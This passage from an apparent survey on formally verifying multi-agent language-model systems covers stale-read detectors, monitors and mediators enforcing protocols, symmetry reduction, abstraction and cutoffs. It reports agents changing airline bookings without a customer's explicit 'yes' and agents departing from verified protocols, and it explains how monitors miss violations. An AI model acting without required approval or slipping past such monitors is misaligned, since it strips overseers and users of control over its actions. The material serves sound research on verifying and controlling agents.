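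Khan defines three more anomalies in the same way. An agent may call a tool that was removed after the agent planned the call, build on another agent's work after that work has been withdrawn, or have its actions take effect in an order it did not intend. Khan wrote a detector for each of the four anomalies and proved that three of the detectors flag exactly the recorded runs that fit the definitions. The detector for withdrawn work also flags harmless runs in which an agent reads a starting value that no recorded operation wrote. Khan also proved that a runtime with locks never produces a stale generation. These are mathematical proofs about program code and do not depend on searching a small number of states, but they assume that the underlying lock mechanism works correctly.

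Khan tested ways to prevent stale generations in three workflows using GPT-4o. Without protection, stale generations occurred in 100% of sessions in which an editor and a reviewer worked on one document, 33% of sessions in a ticket-handling workflow, and none in a workflow where a planner finished before an executor began. Khan designed the workflows to differ in this way, so the rates are not estimates for real deployments. Locking prevented all stale generations, but in the editing workflow it did so by dropping the reviewer's write in every session. In the ticket workflow, it raised costs by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The alternative is to let agents work without locks and check just before each write whether the values they read have changed. This added about 8% to token use in one workflow and no clearly measurable amount in the others. However, stale generations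 still occurred in 3% of ticket sessions, because the version Khan tested did not check agents that only read the ticket and passed on a decision.

Even a detector that has been proved correct can raise alarms that an operator could ignore, because a stale reading does not always change an agent's decision. Khan reran flagged cases with the up-to-date value to see whether the decision changed. It changed in all 43 cases for a reviewer agent, which assessed the document, and in none of 100 for an editor agent, which wrote new text regardless of what was already there.

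### Checking recorded runs

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) also describes a language model as an unpredictable choice inside a larger state machine, but unlike TraceFix, it checks one recorded run at a time. It records the run's events, such as tool calls and human approvals, translates each into one of about 120 states, and checks the recording against temporal-logic formulas built from 23 templates. One template requires human approval before any high-risk tool call, and another forbids sending an email after deleting something. This method can show that a particular run broke a rule, but it can't rule out violations in other runs because it never explores the choices the agent did not make.

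On 15 scenarios, each with a single agent, checking the complete recording was 86.7% accurate. A simpler method that checked conditions on each action separately was 80% accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fang's live monitor, which uses the same kind of formula but has to decide while the agent is running, was only 6.7% accurate. According to Fang, it missed violations spread over more steps than its time limit covered. The number of scenarios is small, and Dantas and colleagues put *AgentVerify* among the 12 of their 38 studies with a high risk of bias. *AgentVerify* offers useful templates for properties, but very little evidence about interactions between agents.

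### What the guarantee covers

A completed search proves that the stated properties hold in the model, within the limits that the modeller set. It does not show whether other properties hold, whether the deployed agents behave as the model does, or whether the stated properties hold beyond those limits.

The model may omit a step that matters. Khan found an example in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a language model requests several tool calls at once, one of LangGraph's standard components runs them at the same time, so the fastest takes effect first. Khan gave GPT-4o-mini five tools for setting up a database and simulated different delays for them. The actions took effect in the wrong order in 22 of 30 runs, sometimes sending live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The conversation record always listed the results in the order GPT-4o-mini had requested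 them. A modeller who relied on that record would naturally treat the five calls as a fixed sequence, and the checker would then wrongly rule out the ordering failure that occurred in most of Khan's runs.

The limits on a search can also hide failures. TraceFix allowed at most three messages to wait in any channel. When Xia and colleagues raised this to five and then seven for five of the hardest tasks, four passed at every limit, while the other ran out of time even at three. Most of Khan's searches covered only two agents. With three agents and six operations, one search checked more than 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing. *S-Bus* (2026), a system that coordinates agents' access to shared data, reports a complete search of 20.8 million states for three agents, but only a search of a reduced model for four. A violation found with two agents is still possible with twenty,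 since the other eighteen can stay idle. However, finding no violation with two agents does not rule one out with twenty, and extending a proof to any number of agents takes further argument.

Developers can sometimes avoid the search altogether. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language in which a developer describes the whole workflow in one place. Software then derives a separate program for each agent and adds messages to the agents indicating which branch the workflow has taken. The paper proves that these programs never deadlock, whatever the agents' language models produce. The proof holds for any number of states, but the developer has to write the workflow in this language.

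The third limit is that a model checker checks only the properties it is given. In one of Bollig and colleagues' examples, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and also to an agent that carries it out. The reviewer's comments reach the final summary, but the executing agent does not wait for them. The workflow can never deadlock, but it can carry out a plan that the reviewer is about to reject. If the agent is supposed to wait for the reviewer's approval, someone has to state that as a property.

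A general property can help when the tester has not thought of a specific one. *CoAgent* recommends serializability, which requires any run with several agents at once to be equivalent to a run in which they go one after another. The $300 total violates this property even if the tester doesn't know about the cap, because three refund agents that obey the cap and go one after another always end at $200. But serializability doesn't rule out failures that can also happen when agents go one at a time, so it would not catch agents that take turns overspending, as most of those in the compensation experiment did.

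None of these methods checks what messages mean. In TraceFix, a message labelled "approved" counts as an approval even if its text is full of objections, and a protocol can pass every check while the agents produce a worthless survey paper. Bollig and colleagues exclude the correctness of model outputs from their guarantee for the same reason. *S-Bus* once defined a harmful race by whether the final state made sense for the agents' goal, but dropped the definition after reviewers objected that there was no agreed way to decide this. Its current definition depends only on which agents read and wrote which versions. Judging content requires the other oracles described earlier, such as a language-model judge, which can make errors.

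### Making agents follow the protocol

The remaining gap is between the verified protocol and agents that depart from it. An obvious reply is that software can force them to comply. Xia and colleagues tested how far this works by running all 48 tasks under four kinds of control, with two models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions, for a total of 3,456 runs. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs in each row:

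| Control | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | Runs meeting every objective |
|---|---|---|
| Agents coordinate in a shared chat, without a protocol | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Verified protocol in the prompt only | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Verified protocol in the prompt, plus a monitor that rejects undeclared messages and lock requests | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| A mediator program handles all messages and locks for the agents | 4.5% | 44.7% |

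The agents in the second and third rows had the same instructions, so the monitor accounts for the drop from 21.1% to 8.8%. The mediator halved the rate again, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator couldn't adapt, whereas agents with more freedom could often find another way to finish. Stricter control therefore isn't always better, but a tester who measured only deadlocks would still choose the mediator.

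With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points under the other two. Both models are small and much less capable than today's best. Stronger agents may depart from the protocol less often, and enforcement would then help less than it did here.

Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to the order of steps, which the monitor did not enforce. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, shows how software can enforce this order for a single agent by offering it only the tools that the protocol allows at each turn. A refund agent, for example, has no tool for proposing a refund until it has verified the customer's identity, and only a human can approve the proposal. The software also checks in advance that every state in the protocol has some route to an outcome.

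Sikaroudi tested the method on airline customer service, where the agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. Simulated customers pushed back with remarks such as "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1. The agent with the restricted tools never did. This was guaranteed, because the same search for the word "yes" was used both to unlock the tools and to identify violations. That search would also have accepted "yes, but not that one". More informatively, the restriction did not significantly reduce the number of tasks completed. With Haiku, the restricted agent completed the task in 105 of 128 runs and the ordinary agent in 112. With GPT-4.1, the restricted agent completed it in 22 of 50 runs and the ordinary agent in 20.

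Even when software enforces each agent's order of steps, the way the agents interact still has to be checked. In all 72 orderings that break the refund cap, every agent reads first and issues second, as its own protocol requires. A model checker would have to find a protocol that is safe for the whole group, and software would have to hold each agent to its part. Xia and colleagues suggest adding a counter that tracks each agent's position in the verified steps. They have not tested it, so it isn't known how much of the 8.8% it would remove, or whether it would make agents as inflexible as the mediator did.

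## Cutting the work when agents are interchangeable

In one counterexample to the refund cap, agents A, B and C each read a total of $0, in that order, and then issue their credits in the same order. Five other counterexamples differ only in which agent goes first, second and third. All three agents follow the same rules, so checking one of the six is enough, and symmetry reduction is a way to skip the other five.

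Every ordering of the refund steps belongs to a set of six like this. The 90 orderings therefore reduce to 15, of which 12 break the cap. Ignoring names also reduces the number of joint states:

| Steps taken so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint states | 1 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 51 |
| Joint states, ignoring names | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 |

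Nobody needs this saving for three agents. For twenty, it can decide whether the search finishes at all.

### Orbits and the quotient model

A permutation is a relabelling of the agents, such as swapping the labels A and B and leaving C unchanged. Three agents have 3! = 6 permutations, including the one that changes nothing. A set of permutations is a group if undoing any of them, or applying any two in succession, gives a permutation in the set.

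The orbit of a joint state is the set of all states that the group can turn it into. Take the state in which A has issued its credit, B has read $100 and C is idle. Its orbit has six members, one for each way of assigning the three roles. If all three agents are idle, the orbit contains only that state.

The quotient model has one state for each orbit. It has a step from one orbit to another if the original model has a step from some member of the first to some member of the second. The checker stores one member of each orbit as its representative. The search is the same as the one described earlier, except that after finding the states one step away, the checker replaces each with its representative before checking the property and looking for the state among those already seen. *Replication and Abstraction* (2010), a survey of these methods, points out that the checker never has to build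 the full model.

### Two conditions

Emerson and Sistla (1996), in *Symmetry and Model Checking*, proved that the quotient gives the same verdict as the full model if every permutation in the group meets two conditions:

- The system: relabelling the agents turns every possible step into another possible step, and leaves the starting state unchanged.
- The property: relabelling the agents does not change the meaning of any statement about a single moment that the property contains.

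The refund cap meets the second condition because "the total is at most $200" names no agent.

The verdicts agree because the paths through the two models correspond. Replacing each state on a real path with its orbit gives a path through the quotient, by definition. Conversely, suppose the quotient has a step from orbit P to orbit Q and another from Q to orbit R. The first comes from some real step s → t and the second from some real step t′ → u, where t and t′ are both in Q but may differ. Some permutation π turns t′ into t. Applying π to the second step gives t → π(u), which is a real step because π is a symmetry of the system, and π(u) is still in R. The real path s → t → π(u) therefore passes through the same three orbits. Repeating the argument turns any path through the quotient into a real one. Since each statement in the property is true for all members of an orbit or for none, checking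 the quotient produces no false alarms and misses no violations.

A counterexample needs the same relabelling to be readable. Without it, the printed trace may appear to show B acting on a total that A read. *Model Repair via Symmetry* (Attie and Cocke, 2022) uses a similar correspondence to repair a system. The method removes states and steps from the quotient until the property holds, then carries the repair over to the full model. In the refund quotient, for example, removing every step in which one agent reads while another is about to issue a credit, as the lock in the earlier repair does, leaves 7 of the 16 states.

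A checker that ignores the second condition can give a wrong answer. In the refund model, the three final states in which one agent has declined form one orbit. If the checker keeps only the state in which C declined, it will report that A never declines, which is false.

The first condition fails if, for example, one agent has a higher spending limit than the others. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses orbits of agents to describe such differences. Many tools rely on the modeller to declare which agents are interchangeable, and Donaldson and Miller (2005) call this potentially error-prone. Software can find some symmetries by itself, and *Regular Symmetry Patterns (Technical Report)* (2015) describes a way to do this for a family of systems of different sizes.

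### Counting agents instead of naming them

If every permutation is a symmetry, the checker can drop the names and record only how many agents are in each local state. For the twenty agents that can each be idle, reading, waiting or writing, one such record is "12 idle, 5 reading, 2 waiting, 1 writing". To count the possible records, picture 20 dots in a row with three dividers that split them into four groups. The dots and dividers fill 23 positions, and the dividers can take any three of them:

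C(23, 3) = (23 × 22 × 21) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,771

These 1,771 records replace about 1.1 trillion joint states. The record with five agents in each local state stands for 11.7 billion of them, while "20 idle" stands for one. A shared credit counter from 0 to 100 still multiplies the number of records by 101, to 178,871.

Adding agents is now cheap. With l local states per agent, Emerson and Sistla put the growth at the order of n^l instead of l^n, and a hundred agents with four local states have only 176,851 records. Adding detail to each agent is still expensive, however. Twenty agents with twenty local states each have about 69 billion records, and a model that tracks what an agent has read, promised and been told could easily need more than twenty. (Counters that stop at "many" would shrink the records further, but they change the model.)

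### Letting one agent stand for all

Counting seems to prevent us from checking properties that follow an individual over time. Suppose we want to check that every agent waiting for a lock eventually gets it. We can tell from the records that whenever someone is waiting, someone eventually gets the lock. But this is also true if agents A and B keep passing the lock between them while C waits forever.

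Emerson and Sistla solve this by splitting the property into one statement per agent. The statement about A is unchanged by any permutation that leaves A in place, so the checker can store A's own state and count how many of the other nineteen agents are in each state. That takes 4 × C(22, 3) = 6,160 records, which is still very few. If all the agents are interchangeable and start in the same state, the checker doesn't need to repeat this for the others, because any run in which C waits forever becomes, after C and A swap names, a possible run in which A waits forever.

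Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted this result to statements about several agents at once, including statements about what agents know. For a statement φ about two agents, their lemma is:

φ(i, j) holds for every pair of different agents if and only if φ(1, 2) holds.

The example for the lemma is a group of robots that move along separate tracks, each with an unreliable position sensor, and have to halt inside a goal region. One property is that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region. This makes 30 × 29 = 870 statements with 30 robots, and 8,010 with 90. The lemma reduces them to a single statement about robots 1 and 2. It assumes that all the robots are copies of one template, and on its own it doesn't reduce the number of robots in the model.

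### The cost of finding a representative

The checker has to find a representative for every state it reaches, so this step has to be fast. With full symmetry, it usually is. The checker sorts the agents' local states into a fixed order, and two states belong to the same orbit exactly when their sorted versions match. If a shared variable names an agent, as in "B holds the lock", the checker has to relabel that too, which is still manageable.

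Sorting stops working when agents store one another's names. If each agent keeps a list of the agents it is waiting for, a joint state contains a network of who is waiting for whom. When four agents are all waiting, sorting by local status can't distinguish two pairs that wait for each other from four agents that wait in a circle. To decide whether two such states belong to the same orbit, the checker has to determine whether their networks are identical apart from the names of the nodes, which is the graph isomorphism problem. Language-model agents that delegate work and wait for replies often store names, so a modeller who wants the full reduction in work has to look for a way to leave the names out.

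Complicated groups of permutations cause the same difficulty even when agents store no names. The orbit problem is to decide whether two states belong to the same orbit. Lin and Zhou (2014), in *A linear-time algorithm for the orbit problem over cyclic groups*, note that it is in general as hard as graph isomorphism, for which no polynomial-time algorithm was known when they wrote. Finding the alphabetically first member of an orbit is NP-hard. Some groups are much easier, including rotations, all permutations, and certain combinations of these. Lin and Zhou's algorithm handles groups generated by repeating a single permutation, and its running time is proportional to the length of the state. They argue that merely polynomial time is not enough, because tools in earlier case studies often spent more time on the orbit problem than on finding the symmetries.

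A common shortcut, also described in *Techniques for Distributed Reachability Analysis with Partial Order and Symmetry based Reductions* (2009), is to choose representatives by a heuristic, such as sorting the agents by everything except the names they store. Some orbits then have several representatives, so the checker does redundant work, but the verdict stays correct. By contrast, assuming a symmetry that doesn't exist can hide a violation.

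Symbolic model checkers have a further problem because they store large sets of states as compressed decision diagrams instead of one by one, and a diagram of which states share an orbit can be too large to build. Appold (2010), in *Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries*, describes three ways around this: allow several representatives per orbit, rewrite the model with counters, or calculate representatives only for states the search reaches. Appold improved the last method by exploring one component's moves at a time and skipping redundant moves when neighbouring components are in the same situation. In the refund model, all three agents start idle, so the checker would need to try only one agent's reading.

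For 800 components that take turns in a critical section, each with only three local states, these changes cut the time from over 14 hours to 17 minutes. With Peterson's protocol, a more elaborate way of taking turns, the older method ran out of memory beyond six components, and the new one needed almost 13 hours for twelve. Both methods used symmetry, so the gap between 800 and 12 comes largely from how complicated each component is.

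### Properties about what agents know

Some properties concern what agents can work out. For example, a company might want several agents to vote on a complaint without any of them being able to tell how a particular colleague voted. In the logic of knowledge, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable joint state that looks the same to that agent. Removing states can therefore make an agent appear to know something it doesn't, even if the removed states are just relabelled copies of others.

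Cohen, Dam and colleagues (2009), in *A symmetry reduction technique for model checking temporal-epistemic logic*, explain this with the muddy children puzzle. Each child can see whether the others have muddy foreheads but cannot see her own. If nobody is muddy, child 1 sees all clean faces, as she would if she alone were muddy. Ordinary symmetry reduction may remove the state in which only child 1 is muddy and keep the one in which only child 2 is. In the reduced model, child 1 then sees all clean faces only when nobody is muddy, so the checker wrongly reports that she knows she is clean.

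Their solution removes the duplicate starting states but changes the test for knowledge. To decide whether child 1 knows that she is clean, the checker also checks relabelled versions of the states it kept. Swapping names 1 and 2 in the state where child 2 is muddy gives a state where child 1 is muddy, which child 1 can't rule out. The checker therefore evaluates the relabelled question, "is child 2 clean?", in the state it kept. The answer is no, so child 1 does not know that she is clean. Cohen and colleagues proved that this test always gives the same result as the full model, under the same two conditions on the system and the property.

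They measured the savings on two problems. In the full muddy children puzzle, the children's father announces that at least one of them is muddy and repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if she is. The property being checked is that a child says she knows exactly when she does. Any two children can swap places, so for n children, n + 1 starting states replace 2^n. With 16 children, the time fell from 2,082 seconds to 37. Memory use fell only from 64 to 38 megabytes, because the new test builds extra decision diagrams.

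The other problem involves cryptographers at a round table who want to find out whether one of them paid for dinner, without revealing who. Each tosses a coin and shows it to the neighbour on the right. Each then announces whether the two coins they can see match, except that a cryptographer who paid says the opposite. An odd number of "no match" announcements means that one of them paid. The property to check is that nobody ever learns that a particular colleague paid. Because each coin is shown to the right-hand neighbour, the only symmetries Cohen and colleagues could use were rotations of the table. With n cryptographers, they needed to keep only the starting states in which cryptographer 1 paid or nobody did, which are 2/(n + 1) of the total. With 14 cryptographers, the number of states fell from 737,280 to 98,304 and the time from 302 seconds to 9. With 13, the time fell only from 35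 seconds to 16. The number of states is a better guide to the saving than running time, which varies erratically with how well the diagrams compress.

Data values can be interchangeable too. In *A data symmetry reduction technique for temporal-epistemic logic*, Cohen and colleagues applied the idea to the random numbers that agents exchange to prove their identity in a security protocol. The particular number an agent draws doesn't matter, as long as the checker tracks which numbers are equal. With five agents, the number of states fell by a factor of 6! = 720, from 651,600 to 905, and the time fell from 7,716 seconds to 9.

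### When the network limits the exchanges

As the cryptographers example shows, agents with identical instructions may still not be freely interchangeable, because who is connected to whom can matter. Emerson and Sistla proved that if all agents run the same program and every shared variable links exactly two of them, any relabelling of the agents that preserves the network is a symmetry of the system. If every agent is connected to every other, all relabellings qualify. In a ring of n agents, only the n rotations and their mirror images do, which gives 2n relabellings in total.

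If each of four agents either holds a token or does not, there are 16 joint states. When every agent is connected to every other, only the number of tokens matters, so there are five orbits. On a ring there are six, because two tokens can be next to each other or on opposite sides. The difference matters in Lin and Zhou's example protocol, where agents pass tokens to their neighbours and two tokens merge when they meet. Adjacent tokens can merge in one step, but opposite ones need at least two. If the four agents stand in a line, the only nontrivial symmetry is reversing the line, which leaves ten orbits.

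The effect is much larger with twenty agents. These counts again assume four local states per agent and no shared variables:

| Network of 20 agents | Permitted relabellings | Joint states left |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected to everyone | 20!, about 2.4 × 10^18 | 1,771 |
| One hub and 19 agents around it | 19!, about 1.2 × 10^17 | 6,160 |
| Hierarchy: four connected leaders, each with four workers | 7,962,624 | 16,701,685 |
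| Ring | 40 | about 27.5 billion |
| Line | 2 | about 550 billion |

At a million states per second, the hierarchy takes about 17 seconds and the ring almost eight hours. An orchestrator that hands out tasks to identical workers is a hub, so symmetry reduction works well for it. It works even better for the refund agents, because the ledger that connects them is not an agent and handles all of them the same way. A pipeline in which each agent passes its work to the next has no symmetry, because even reversing the line would change the direction of the work.

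Namjoshi (2013), in *Model Checking in Bits and Pieces*, notes that for rings, meshes and several other regular networks, the savings from symmetry usually grow at most in proportion to the number of agents, which is too little to offset exponential growth in the number of states. Namjoshi proposes using local symmetry instead. On a ring, every agent has one neighbour on each side, so all positions look alike locally, even though most pairs of agents can't swap places. The checker works out which states each agent can reach, considering only that agent and what it shares with its neighbours. If the agents' neighbourhoods match, and their neighbours' neighbourhoods match in turn, the result for one agent can be reused for the others.

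Checking one agent at a time in this way can be very fast. For a ring of 3,000 dining philosophers, it took about one second to prove that no two neighbours ever eat at the same time. The standard model checker SPIN ran out of memory with about ten philosophers.

However, the calculation can fail to prove a property that is true. In one of Namjoshi's examples, all agents share a lock that records only whether it is free. A checker that examines one agent at a time can't rule out that two agents hold the lock at once, although this never happens. Adding a variable that records which agent last took the lock completes the proof. A failed proof of this kind may therefore mean only that the model needs another variable, whereas a counterexample from a full search always shows a real fault in the model.

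## Simplifying the model and covering any number of agents

Symmetry reduction merges joint states that differ only in the agents' names, so the verdict stays the same. Abstraction also merges states that differ in other ways, on the assumption that those differences don't affect the property being checked. This can save far more work, and some abstractions cover every possible number of agents at once. But checking the simplified model can give a different verdict from checking the original.

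### False alarms and missed violations

An abstract state stands for a set of states in the original model. The modeller still has to decide which steps connect the abstract states, and Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, use both of the standard options. A may-abstraction contains every step of the original model and possibly some impossible ones. A must-abstraction contains only steps that the original can really take, but possibly not all of them. For a property that has to hold in every run, such as the refund cap, this determines what a result means:

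| Result of the search | May-abstraction | Must-abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | The property holds in the original | Inconclusive, since the search may have missed a violation |
| Violation | Inconclusive, since it may be a false alarm | The violation is real |

The quotient model used for symmetry is built like a may-abstraction, but it raises no false alarms because a relabelling can always join the separate steps into one real path. When a may-abstraction merges states that differ by more than a relabelling, the checker can combine a step from one state with a step from another and report a run that could never happen.

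Both kinds of abstraction have already come up. Treating a language model's decision as an unpredictable choice is a may-abstraction, as long as the list of choices is complete. A search with three refund agents works like a must-abstraction of a shop with twenty. Any violation it finds is real, but it misses every pattern that needs four or more agents.

### Refining the model after a false alarm

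Suppose the modeller takes the refund model with the lock and drops each agent's memory of the total it has read. Without that memory, an agent that has read $200 looks just like one that has read $0, so the abstract model lets it issue a credit. The checker then reports a run in which A and B each issue a credit, then C reads the ledger and issues a third.

The usual remedy is a loop known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

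1. Check the abstract model. If it has no violation, the property holds in the original.
2. If there is a counterexample, replay it step by step in the original model.
3. If every step is possible and the property fails, the violation is real.
4. Otherwise, find the states that the abstraction should have kept apart, split them, and return to step 1.

Here the replay stops at C's credit, because C has read $200 and can only decline. The modeller therefore splits "has read" into "cleared to issue", for readings of $0 or $100, and "must decline", for $200. The new model is still simpler than the original, which keeps all three readings separate, but it is detailed enough to prove that the cap holds.

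Software can automate this loop, but Jamroga and Kim note that abstractions refined until they lose nothing are typically hard to compute or shrink the model too little, and quite often both. Modellers often settle for an approximation they choose by hand.

### Counting up to "many"

A modeller who counts identical agents exactly must still fix their number. Counter abstraction removes this requirement by recording every count above a set limit as "many".

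A refund agent needs four local states: idle, cleared to issue, issued and declined. An agent that reads $200 can go straight to "declined", since its last step doesn't change the ledger. The ledger doesn't need its own state, because the total is $100 times the number of agents that have issued a credit. If we record the number of agents in each local state only as 0, 1 or many (two or more), there are at most 3^4 = 81 abstract states, however many agents the shop runs.

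The counters do lose information. When one agent leaves a group of "many", either one or many may remain, so the abstract model has to include both possibilities. With the lock in place, the search soon reaches this run:

| Step | Event | Idle | Cleared | Issued | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | many | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | An agent reads $0 | many | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | It issues a credit | many | 0 | 1 | 0 |
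| 3 | Another agent reads $100 | many | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | It issues a credit | many | 0 | many | 0 |

"Many issued" could mean two credits, which the cap allows, or three, which it forbids, so a checker that must catch every violation has to raise an alarm. Replaying the four steps in the original model gives a total of exactly $200, so the alarm is false.

The refinement lets each counter take the values 0, 1, 2 or "3 or more", which raises the maximum to 4^4 = 256 abstract states. Starting from three or more idle agents, the locked model can reach only 23 of them, and none has three or more credits. The lock therefore protects the cap for any number of agents from three up. One or two agents could never break the cap, since each issues at most one credit. Without the lock, the same counters produce a real counterexample, in which three agents read $0 before any of them issues a credit.

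A larger cap requires counters that go higher. With a cap of $1,000, the checker must distinguish ten credits from eleven, so each counter needs twelve values and there can be up to 12^4 = 20,736 abstract states. But only the "issued" counter needs this much detail. If the other three stay at 0, 1 or many, the maximum is 3^3 × 12 = 324 states.

Raising the counter limit doesn't remove every false alarm. Suppose the property is that every agent eventually finishes. Once two agents have issued credits, the next idle agent reads $200 and declines. If "3 or more" agents were idle before this step, "3 or more" may still be idle afterwards, so the abstract model can repeat the step forever. A real shop would run out of idle agents, however many it started with. Raising the limit to "100 or more" allows the same loop. To rule it out, the modeller has to add a rule that if a counter keeps going down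 and never goes up, it eventually reaches zero.

### Removing variables from each agent

Counter abstraction simplifies the group but leaves each agent's local states as they are. Jamroga and Kim instead simplify each agent by removing variables from its description. Their software works out which values a variable could have at each point in an agent's process, then replaces every step that uses the variable with one copy for each possible value. For example, if it removes a voter's memory of the vote, the voter may later reveal a vote for any of the candidates. The software can also merge values, as with the readings of $0 and $100, or apply the change to only part of the process. It doesn't need to build the full model, which may be too large.

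The test case was a simplified postal election with one election authority and several voters. The property to check was that the authority never counts more votes than the voting packages it sent out, and never sends more packages than there are voters. One abstraction removed each voter's memory of the vote and of whether they had signed the declaration. Another removed some information about how voters wanted to receive their packages. With six voters and two candidates, the two abstractions together cut the model from 34.1 million states to 207,000 and the checking time from 170 seconds to under 2. None of the checks that finished raised a false alarm.

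With three candidates, the full model ran out of memory at six voters, whereas the abstract one could handle eight. The gain was only three voters because removing variables slows state explosion but doesn't stop it. Each additional voter still multiplied the number of abstract states by about seven.

Jamroga and Kim also tried must-abstractions on a false property. These cut the number of states even further but saved almost no time, because a checker can stop at the first violation and it already found one almost immediately in the full model.

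*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models with clocks. Its example is based on Estonian elections, where people can vote by post, online or at a polling station, each within its own time window. In the example, a coercer threatens to punish anyone who votes. With four voters and three candidates, the best abstraction cut the number of states from 79 million to 400,000 and the time from 369 seconds to 5. Another abstraction left the number of states essentially unchanged.

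The difference shows how much the choice of which variables to remove matters. According to Kim and colleagues, the property should not depend on the removed variables, and the remaining variables should depend on them as little as possible. They see no easy way to automate the choice and recommend asking someone who knows the application. For the refund agents, that person could safely remove the customer's name and the wording of the reply, but not the distinction between a reading that permits a credit and one that rules it out.

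### Why no method works for every system

The counter abstraction settled whether the refund cap holds for any number of agents. But Kouvaros and Lomuscio point out, citing a 1986 paper by Apt and Kozen, that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give a correct answer for every system and every property.

A row of identical agents can act as a computer if each agent stores one cell of the computer's memory and exchanges messages with its neighbours. A row of n agents can run any program until the program needs more than n cells, so some row is long enough to finish the program if and only if the program eventually finishes. A checker that could decide whether a row of some length ever reaches the "finished" state could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

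Researchers therefore look for restricted classes of system in which an answer is possible. One approach is to find a cutoff, a number c for which

the property holds with c agents if and only if it holds with every number n ≥ c.

The result of a single search with c agents then holds for all larger groups. Two is not a cutoff for the unlocked refund model, because it takes three agents to break the cap.

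### Where cutoffs exist

Kouvaros and Lomuscio first found cutoffs for agents that either act on their own or all take the same step together. In this class, the smallest cutoff is the number of agents the property mentions. In the earlier robot example, "a robot that enters the goal region never leaves it" mentions one robot, so checking a single robot is enough. "Whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region" concerns two robots at a time, so the cutoff is two.

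The drawback is that the environment can't treat agents differently, such as by giving a lock to one and making the others wait. To allow different treatment, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, let the environment interact with one agent at a time. In their example, any number of trains share a tunnel with room for one, and a controller switches the light to red when a train enters and back to green when it leaves. They proved that a property mentioning m agents has a cutoff of 2 or m, whichever is larger, if the environment passes a test. The test roughly requires the environment to return to its starting state before it can deal with a different agent. Their software runs this test on a model with only one agent.

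The savings are very large compared with checking a big group directly, where both experiments had a time limit of one hour:

| Example | Largest group that finished | Group that ran out of time | Check at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 60 robots, 868 seconds | 90 robots | 2 robots, under 0.1 seconds |
| Trains | 60 trains, 1,317 seconds | 80 trains | 2 trains, under 0.1 seconds |

Even the searches that finished proved nothing about larger groups, whereas the two-agent checks did.

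A plain lock passes the test because it is free again after each use, but the refund ledger fails because it keeps a record of every credit. The theorem therefore gives no cutoff for the refund cap, even though the counter abstraction shows that the lock works for any number of agents. When the test fails, a cutoff may still exist, but the tester has to try another method.

Some systems have no cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio construct one in which an agent can repeat its task only after another agent has permanently dropped out, so the number of repetitions depends on the size of the group. For any proposed cutoff c, they can write a property that holds with c agents and fails with c + 1. They also exclude properties that refer to "the next step", because these can be used to count the agents, which makes the problem undecidable again.

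All these results assume that every agent is a copy of one template. Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method that needs no cutoff and allows several templates. It starts from a formula describing the bad states and works backwards to find the states that could lead to them. Each formula covers any number of agents, and the search ends when it reaches a possible starting state or finds no new states. Felli and colleagues proved that the search always ends if the conditions for each action and the description of the bad states meet a restriction on how they refer to other agents.

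However, adding templates makes the search much slower. In the paper's example, a swarm of robots attacks a position defended by a cannon. With one template for the attackers, the search took about 3 seconds. With two, three and four templates, it took 48, 367 and 1,530 seconds respectively, even though the added templates were only copies of the first.

### The group size at which a pattern appears

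With a cutoff, the tester knows when to stop trying larger groups. An operator may also want to know the emergence threshold, the smallest group in which a pattern can occur. For the unlocked refund agents, the threshold is three with a $200 cap and eleven with a $1,000 cap. In the second case, a company could run ten agents without the failure and introduce it by adding an eleventh.

The swarm also has a threshold. In one version, each cannon shot hits at least one robot at the targeted waypoint, but not necessarily all of them. A well-timed shot will stop a lone attacker, but if two attackers move together, one might get through.

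If additional agents can always stay idle, a violation that appears at the threshold remains possible in every larger group. The tester can then check groups of increasing size, starting with one agent, and stop at the first violation or at the cutoff, if there is one. But some patterns disappear as the group grows. For example, if a second agent has to approve every refund, an agent working alone waits forever, and adding another agent removes the problem. In such cases, the tester has to check each size separately.

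*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends both questions to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. It reduces checking a property for any number of agents, and finding the group size at which a pattern emerges, to checks on a limited number of agents. The paper tests the method on a social dilemma about guarding. The neural network in these agents only handles perception, and ordinary program code chooses the action. A language-model agent uses a much larger network for both, so the result does not yet cover the agents that companies are deploying.

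### Learning a model from logs

So far, someone has had to write down what each agent can do. With language-model agents, it is tempting to learn this from their logs, which also show how often each step occurs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, do this in four steps, which they illustrate with a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on:

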